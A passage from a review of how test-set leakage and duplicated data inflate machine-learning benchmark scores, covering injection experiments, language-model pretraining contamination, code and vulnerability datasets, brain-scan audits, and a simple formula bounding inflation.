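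The copies raised the score so little because a memorised copy helps only if its training label matches the test label, and here the two often differed. People labelled the test images, but a vision-language model labelled the training images, including the near-duplicates. The model's labels match the human ones on only about 66% of the test images, so a network that memorised them perfectly would score hardly better than the 64.3% it already had. When Lobandi and colleagues scored the same test images against the model's labels instead, the copies added 3.0 points.

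The leaky version was trained only once, so the experiment cannot rule out a small effect. Macro-F1 rose by 1.3 points, so the copies may have helped with rare classes.

### Injecting copies at random

Test items that leaked into the training data by accident differ from other test items in ways a researcher may not know about. Injection, which means deliberately copying test items into the training data, avoids this problem if the items are chosen at random. The leaked and clean items should then be equally hard on average. Varying the number of copies also shows whether the effect grows as an item is repeated more often.

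Roth measured how much leakage raised scores on 2,047 tabular datasets, in which each example is a row of numbers or categories and the model chooses between two classes. Roth ran the same cross-validation twice on each dataset with the same train-test splits, changing only whether some test rows were copied into the training data. The effect of leakage was the difference in AUC between the two runs.

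The table gives this difference as an effect size, the average increase in AUC divided by its standard deviation across datasets. If the average increase were 0.02 and the standard deviation 0.04, the effect size would be 0.5.

| Model | 5% duplication | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
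| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

Every model's score rose with the share of copies, and the models that can store individual examples gained most. A nearest-neighbour model keeps all its training rows, so it finds the copy of a test row. An unrestricted decision tree can keep splitting the data until it fits every row. Logistic regression has only one weight per feature, so it has little capacity to memorise a single case.

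Effect sizes can make small changes look large, because they measure how consistent an increase is as well as how big. At 10% duplication, the models that memorise most gained about 0.013 to 0.026 in AUC, less than the 0.040 gained by trying ten model configurations and reporting the best test score. But the difference in gains between model types grew quickly with duplication. The decision tree gained 0.011 more than logistic regression at 5% duplication and 0.064 more at 30%, which is enough to change which of two models looks better.

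The inflation also depends on dataset size. Roth oversampled the rarer class, which creates copies too, and found an inflation of 0.247 in samples of 50 rows and 0.069 in samples of 2,000. The models relied less on the copies when they had more genuine examples to learn from.

These results support a general pattern, but other fields can't use them to correct their own scores. Roth attributes the order of the models to their capacity to memorise, but did not measure that capacity separately. Some models were tested on only about half the datasets, so small differences between rows of the table may not be meaningful. The experiments did not include neural networks, images, text or tasks with more than two classes. Copies injected at random also differ from mined copies, which tend to be of popular items and may have wrong or conflicting labels.

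### Test-set copies in language-model pretraining

Injection takes a lot of compute for language models because each dose can require a new pretraining run. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, reduced the compute needed by giving different questions different doses within one run. They combined questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and removed near-duplicates, because training on one question could have helped the model answer a similar one. They then held out 10,000 questions and inserted each of the others into the training data between 4 and 144 times, at random positions.

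The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, called the Chinchilla amount after the model whose developers recommended it. The paper reports the third dose inconsistently, as both 32 and 36 copies.

| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 or 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
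| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies were enough to add 6 to 16 points. With training data fixed at 7 billion tokens, they added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to the largest model's.

More training data reduced the gain from leaked questions. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies of a question added 18 points when the model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that amount. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early and then continued training on new text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of data, even questions with 144 copies had no measurable advantage.

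Similar forgetting occurred in OLMo-7B, a much larger public model. Training on four copies of each question from four benchmarks raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, although about two points remained on two of the benchmarks.

Part of the reason is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the contributions of earlier updates by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, only about 5% of an early update remains. By this calculation, updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had practically vanished by the end. The argument is indirect, because an early update also influences all the later ones, but in the experiments forgetting was even faster than calculated.

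*The Contamination Paradox* offers a broader explanation of why the effect of leakage ranges from large to negligible. How much a model memorises depends on its capacity and on how much memorising the test set would reduce its training error. That reduction depends on the test set's share of the training tokens, so adding fresh data weakens the effect of leakage even if the number of test-set copies stays the same.

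*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) found this pattern in larger models. A few copies had a larger effect on 8-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens than on those trained on 500 billion. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens showed large effects only at high doses.

The effects of the smallest doses are the hardest to measure, because groups of questions are never exactly equally difficult. In that study, the possible imbalance between groups was about as large as the effect of four copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the forgetting experiment and found a significant effect at the lowest dose but none at the intermediate ones, which it attributes to differences between the groups. It confirmed that models forget most of the contamination, but they still scored significantly higher on questions with 144 copies after five Chinchilla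 amounts of data, so forgetting may be less complete than Bordt and colleagues found.

### When the model has to write the answer

The dose needed to raise a score also depends on the task. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. They trained a separate model for each dose, from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. This let them compare doses on the same questions, but it limited them to models of at most 344 million parameters.

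With up to 10 copies, the scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models, but at around 100 copies they jumped to nearly the maximum. A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, whereas it can go wrong at any of several hundred tokens in a written solution. Even one copy made the reference solutions easier for the models to predict, so they had learned something from the copies even when there were too few to raise their scores much.

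Almost all of the gain was memorisation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to those of uncontaminated models, which were practically zero. Adding randomness to the choice of each token had a similar effect. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40 for models with 1,000 copies, and by a factor of about 2 for models with few copies. However, models this small cannot solve competition problems, so the experiment cannot show how memorisation interacts with real mathematical ability in a larger model.

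The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up roughly 2% of the largest model's 6.9 billion training tokens. With 16 times as much fresh data, the share would be about 0.13%. In the experiments, diluting the leaked copies with extra data made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the solutions, although extra data helped uncontaminated models. Finetuning on the benchmark's training problems had the same two effects, and it hurt the contaminated models because it overwrote some of the memorised solutions. A lower test score after finetuning can therefore mean that the model has forgotten leaked answers rather than become less capable.

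The advantage from leaked copies fades only if training continues on new text. When Bordt and colleagues inserted the copies and then trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage levelled off above zero. Copies spread throughout training also had more effect than copies concentrated at the beginning or the end. A model that makes many passes over a mined dataset of ordinary size sees any leaked copies at intervals throughout training and gets no new data, and Pearl's inflation grew with every pass. Little new data follows a leak in finetuning, the last stage of training, where even reworded duplicates raised scores in the experiments described earlier.

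## What happened to reported results when leaks were removed

Removing leaks has halved some published scores and left others unchanged. The leakage rate explains only part of the difference. In a JavaScript collection, about a quarter of the test files had near-copies in training, and those copies doubled one model's accuracy on the names in the code. In a benchmark of translations into formal logic, almost a third of the test rows shared a problem with the training data, but the overlap raised the score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

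### Code models in 2018

Allamanis tested several code models trained on data with duplicates, as was normal at the time. He scored each model on a test set that included files with a near-copy in the training data, and again with those files removed. Both versions kept only one file from each group of near-copies, so repeats within the test set could not affect the result. The same trained model produced both scores, so differences in training could not affect the comparison, but the copied files may have been easier even for a model that had never seen them.

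The simplest model, which predicts the next token of a JavaScript file from the tokens before it, got 17.7% of identifiers right when the test included copies and 8.6% when it did not. The table also includes JsNice and two other tools well known at the time: PHOG, which completes code, and code2vec, which suggests names for methods. The code2vec scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). The other scores are accuracies.

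| Model and task | With copies | Without copies | Points gained | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, all tokens | 55.1% | 49.1% | 6.0 | 12% |
| Language model, identifiers | 17.7% | 8.6% | 9.1 | 10% |
| PHOG, types of syntax element | 75.7% | 71.8% | 3.9 | 14% |
| PHOG, identifiers | 61.4% | 48.9% | 12.5 | 24% |
| PHOG, quoted strings | 43.9% | 25.6% | 18.3 | 25% |
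| JsNice, variable names | 55.0% | 34.4% | 20.6 | 31% |
| code2vec, method names | 51.0% | 44.7% | 6.3 | 11% |

The last column is the points gained divided by the difference between 100% and the clean score. For the language model's identifiers, this is 9.1/91.4, or 10%.

Allamanis concludes that duplicates inflate scores most for rare content, such as identifiers, which a model can hardly predict unless the file was in its training data. When duplicates were removed, the language model's relative accuracy fell by 51% on identifiers and by only 11% on all tokens. But a model with a low clean score also has more to gain from duplicates. As a share of the gap between its clean score and a perfect score, the language model gained no more on identifiers than on all tokens. By the same measure, PHOG gained more on identifiers and strings than on syntax types, so rarity may have an effect of its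 own, but much of the pattern comes from low clean scores.

In another experiment, Allamanis changed only the size of the language model's token vectors. The gap between the scores with and without copies widened as the vectors got larger.

Allamanis also retrained the models without duplicates. On the clean test set, code2vec improved from 44.7 to 46.0, but JsNice fell from 34.4% to 29.4%, possibly because it had less data to learn from. Most of the other scores changed by about a point or less. These results are more mixed than Allamanis's conclusion that duplicates in training almost always make a model worse on new code.

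The study excluded one task, choosing the right variable for a given place in C# code, because it had almost no leakage. About 10.6% of the files in the collection were surplus copies, but only 0.5% of the task's examples were duplicates, because the copied files were mostly auto-generated and contained few places suitable for the task. A leakage rate for files can therefore greatly overstate the rate for examples.

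### Passwords and keys in source code

Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in public code. SecretBench, a dataset mined from GitHub, contains 97,479 strings that look like such secrets, and a detector has to identify the real ones. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) gave their models the 200 characters on either side of each string, but not the string itself. In 69.3% of the samples, this text was identical to that of at least one other sample.

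The experiments used 23,352 samples in seven programming languages. Of these, 13,779 were exact copies, with only 653 distinct texts among them, an average of 21 occurrences per text. When a random fifth of the samples goes into the test set, a text with that many copies almost always ends up in both the training and test sets.

Soltaniani and Ghafari compared three set-ups. They first used all the samples for training and testing. Then they kept one sample from each group of exact copies, which left near-duplicates on both sides of the split. Finally, they tested only on texts with no exact or near copy anywhere, and trained on everything else, including the duplicates. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients.

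| Model | All samples | Exact copies removed | Tested only on unique texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| LSTM (a small neural network) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| GraphCodeBERT, frozen, with a small classifier on top | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GraphCodeBERT, fully finetuned | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The random forest's performance fell mainly in recall. The model found 86% of the real secrets in the original data, 71% after exact copies were removed, and 56% among unique texts.

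Leakage probably does not explain all of these drops, because the training and test data both changed between set-ups. Removing exact copies cut the dataset by more than half, and texts without any copy may be unusual and therefore harder. Soltaniani and Ghafari could have made a cleaner comparison by scoring the models from the first set-up separately on test samples with and without a copy in the training data.

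GraphCodeBERT is the largest of these models, but when fully finetuned, its performance fell the least after leaks were removed, so larger models do not always gain more from leakage. This is probably because GraphCodeBERT was pretrained on 2.3 million functions before it was trained on SecretBench, so it could classify most new texts without having copies of them in the training set. With its pretrained part frozen, its performance fell twice as much.

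### Why the PrimeVul drop is hard to attribute

The largest drop in F1 in this literature comes from the vulnerability dataset PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter code model, on the older dataset BigVul. Its F1 was 68.26% on BigVul but 3.09% on PrimeVul. When they trained it on PrimeVul instead, its F1 on PrimeVul was 18.05%. Four other models showed the same pattern.

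Duplicates are only one of the differences between the two datasets:

- In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions have an exact copy in training. In PrimeVul, none do.
- Only 25% of the functions that BigVul labels vulnerable really are, according to an earlier manual check. For PrimeVul, the figure is 86% or 92%, depending on which of its two labelling rules applied.
- PrimeVul has a smaller share of vulnerable functions. Its test set contains 695 of them and 25,216 safe ones.
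- PrimeVul trains on older commits and tests on newer ones, and it keeps each commit whole. BigVul's split is random.

By a rough calculation, exact copies of vulnerable functions account for at most about 9 points of the 65-point drop in F1. Suppose BigVul's test set has 1,000 vulnerable functions, and StarCoder2 flags 1,000 functions, 683 of them correctly. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of vulnerable functions and flags, so it is 2 × 683/2,000, or 68.3%. If the model recognised all 127 copied functions and would have missed every one without a copy in training, the F1 without leakage would be 2 × 556/1,873, or 59.4%. Near-duplicates and functions from the same commit may account for more of the drop, but Ding and colleagues did not measure how many there were.

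The class balance of the test set affects F1 even if the model stays the same. A detector that flags every function has an F1 of 5.2% on PrimeVul's full test set and 66.7% on a test set with equal numbers of safe and vulnerable functions. Ding and colleagues gave vulnerable functions up to 40 times more weight in training to compensate for the imbalance. This raised F1 only slightly, so imbalance in the training data does not seem to be the main problem. However, reweighting does not change the imbalance in the test set.

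The 3.09% also reflects training on BigVul's poor labels, so 18.05% is the fairer comparison. To isolate the effect of duplicates, Ding and colleagues would have had to remove only the duplicates from BigVul and retrain. Croft and colleagues' experiment on D2A, described earlier, is stronger evidence that duplicates can dominate a result in this field.

### What newer models reach on PrimeVul

StarCoder2's scores do not show how well current models perform. Most recent papers use PrimeVul's paired test, in which a model classifies a vulnerable function and its repaired version separately and gets credit only if both labels are correct.

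In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models on 200 of these pairs. In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) gave 22 open-weight models access to retrieved examples or descriptions of known flaws. *VulTriage* (2026) prompts a model several times and adds information about the code's structure and likely flaws. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a small classifier to detect flaws from a language model's internal activations as the model reads a function.

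| System | Pairs with both functions right | Source |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | 2.3% | Ding and colleagues |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 12.9% | Ding and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | Cichoń and Dmitruk |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | Cichoń and Dmitruk |
| Grok 4.3 | 18% | Cichoń and Dmitruk |
| Best open-weight model with retrieval | 22% | Kaniewski and colleagues |
| REVA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 22.3% | Lbath and Amini |
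| VulTriage with GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.0% | Lbath and Amini |
| VulTriage with GPT-4o | 33.8% | *VulTriage* |

Lbath and Amini could not reproduce the 33.8%. Cichoń and Dmitruk also cite a higher result, 64%, from *Security Is Relative* (2026), in which several AI agents first write a specification of how the code should behave.

The scores are low mostly because models give both functions in a pair the same answer. A model that flags functions at random with probability q gets q(1 − q) of the pairs right, which is 25% for q = 0.5 but only 9% for q = 0.9. GPT-5.2 flags most functions, so its 8% does not mean it does worse than guessing. On a larger collection of pairs, it got 11.1% right and reversed the labels in only 1.9%, whereas random flagging would make these two numbers equal.

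These tests do not include the newest models, and in most of them the input is little more than a single function, which is sometimes not enough to decide whether a flaw exists. Lbath and Amini note that agents able to explore a whole project and run tools find real vulnerabilities. Leakage could also have raised the recent scores, since PrimeVul was public before any of the models Cichoń and Dmitruk tested came out.

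### Scores that hardly moved

Autoformalisation translates a problem from ordinary language into formal logic that a program can check. A translation can run without errors and still represent the wrong problem, for example by reversing a "greater than" sign. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) finetuned a language model to detect such mistakes.

The test set has 950 translations of 197 problems, and none of the problem identifiers occurs in the training data. But comparing the wording of the problems showed that 298 rows (31.4%) shared a problem with the training set. The data pipeline had issued 34 problem statements twice under different identifiers. The model's AUC was 0.961 on all rows, 0.982 on the rows with a shared problem, and 0.955 on the 652 rows with new problems.

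The effect was small because the repeated text did not contain the answer. The same problem can have both correct and faulty translations, and only 44 rows also repeated the translation. When Singh and colleagues showed the model only the problem, its AUC was 0.521, about the same as guessing. An earlier version, trained without deliberately altered translations, reached 0.751 from the problem alone because some problems lead to more faulty translations than others, so shared problems could have helped that version more.

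Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures from an online shop, has a low leakage rate. In *Training on Test Data*, Geier (2019) judged 5.98% of its 10,000 test images to be very similar to a training image. Removing these images lowered the accuracy of four simple classifiers by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The drop could have been at most 1.5 points, even if the classifiers had got every removed image right. Some of the removed images probably showed different garments from their training matches, since Geier allowed a pair to differ in one feature, such as the buttons or the pattern. One of the four classifiers, a random forest, can memorise individual images but lost less accuracy than either linear classifier, so the removed images may simply have been easy to classify.

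Shared sources can also have little effect. Lbath and Amini first cross-validated their classifier with each commit kept on one side of the split, then did the same with each project. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, but that is 8% to 17% of the 16.2 points by which the best version (66.2%) beat guessing (50%).

### Brain scans and the meaning of a stable score

In the widely used collection of brain scans described earlier, 460 of the 1,600 test images match a training image. A model has to classify each scan as one of three types of tumour or as having no tumour. Vangala and colleagues trained nine networks and scored each on the full test set, then again without the 460 matching images. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the four classes. The best network, ConvNeXt-T, scored 0.950 both times. The average score over all nine networks was 0.009 higher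 after the removal.

Vangala and colleagues give three possible reasons. The leaked images may be no easier than the others. Twelve passes through the training data, with random crops and flips, may be too few for the networks to memorise individual scans. Or the networks may already get most images right through shortcuts, so memorising scans adds little.

Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and it doesn't rule out inflation. The weakest network scored 0.589 on the full test set and 0.622 without the leaked images, which suggests that those images are harder than the rest. ConvNeXt-T did equally well on both sets, perhaps because it had trained on copies of the harder images. To measure difficulty directly, the team tested two models that had not trained on the collection. BiomedCLIP, which is designed for biomedical images, scored 0.035 higher on the leaked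 images than on the rest, while the general-purpose CLIP scored 0.101 lower. A better test would be to retrain the networks without the matching training images and score them on the same 460 test images.

The audit's main argument is that a stable score after removing duplicates would not show that the benchmark is sound, because two other problems would remain. One is patient overlap between the training and test sets. The team traced 201 test images to an original release that records patient numbers, and 192 of those images (95.5%) came from patients who also had scans in the training set.

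The other problem is that the scans without tumours came from a different source than most of the scans with tumours. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy in separating scans with and without tumours was 0.959, compared with 0.967 for ResNet-50 and 0.989 for the best network. The networks receive only the pixels, resized to a fixed format, but pixels can also carry traces of the source, such as differences in brightness or framing. A high score therefore does not show whether a network has learned to recognise tumours or sources.

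Both problems affect test images with and without a duplicate. If every image benefits from a patient seen in training or a clue to the image's source, deleting some of the images does not change the average score.

Testing on another collection may not solve this either. SARTAJ is a popular choice for a second test, but it was one of the sources of the larger collection, which contains 82.9% of SARTAJ's images. After the team removed the overlap, the networks scored on average 0.030 lower on SARTAJ than on the original test set. But the remaining images still came from a source represented in training, and some of SARTAJ's labels are wrong.

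### What predicts inflation

For a score that counts right answers, inflation is the product of three quantities:

inflation = p × h × m.

Here p is the leakage rate, h is the share of leaked items that the model would get wrong without the copies, and m is the share of those errors that the copies correct, minus any new errors they cause. Since m is at most 1, the inflation cannot exceed p × h.

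Researchers rarely know h, but the error rate on clean items is a reasonable estimate if leaked and clean items are equally hard. The table uses this estimate to compare the ceiling with the measured difference between scores with and without leaked items. It includes two cases from earlier sections, the CIFAR-100 photographs and the Malimg malware images.

| Case | Leakage rate | Error on clean items | Ceiling, in points | Measured difference |
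|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg, ResNet-50 | 33% | 0.9% | 0.3 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 6.0% | 16.0% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Brain scans, ConvNeXt-T | 28.8% | 5.0% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 8.9% | 28.3% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Brain scans, weakest network | 28.8% | 37.8% | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| JavaScript identifiers, language model | about 24% | 91.4% | about 22 | 9.1 |

Leakage could raise scores only slightly for Malimg and ConvNeXt-T, which were already close to perfect, and for Fashion-MNIST, where few images leaked. The weakest brain-scan network's score could have risen much more but showed no gain, so either the network did not memorise the copies or the leaked images were much harder than the others.

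The remaining factors mostly affect m. The next table shows which of them researchers have varied while holding the rest of the experiment fixed.

| Factor | Best evidence | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate | Roth copied different shares of the test rows into training | Yes |
| Repetition of each copy | Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions between 4 and 144 times | Yes |
| Model capacity | Allamanis enlarged one language model | Yes, within one design |
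| Length of training | In the caption-grader study, Pearl's advantage on copied samples grew with each pass | Yes, for one model |
| Whether the copy contains the right answer | In the hardware dataset, copies helped much more when the test used the same labels as training | Yes, for one dataset |
| Rarity of the content | PHOG gained more on strings than on syntax types | No, because the clean scores also differed |
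| Room below a perfect score | The ceiling follows from arithmetic, but the comparisons are between different datasets | Only the ceiling |

SecretBench, where the average duplicated text has 21 copies, fits the evidence on repetition, but nobody varied the number of copies. The suggestion that twelve passes were too few to memorise the brain scans is also untested, because Vangala and colleagues used only one training schedule.

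Capacity is the easiest of these factors to misread. A larger model can memorise more, which raises m, but it can also generalise better, which lowers h. In Allamanis's experiment, the first effect was stronger. Pretraining can make the second effect stronger, as it probably did for GraphCodeBERT, so it is not possible to predict from a model's size alone how much a leak will raise its score.
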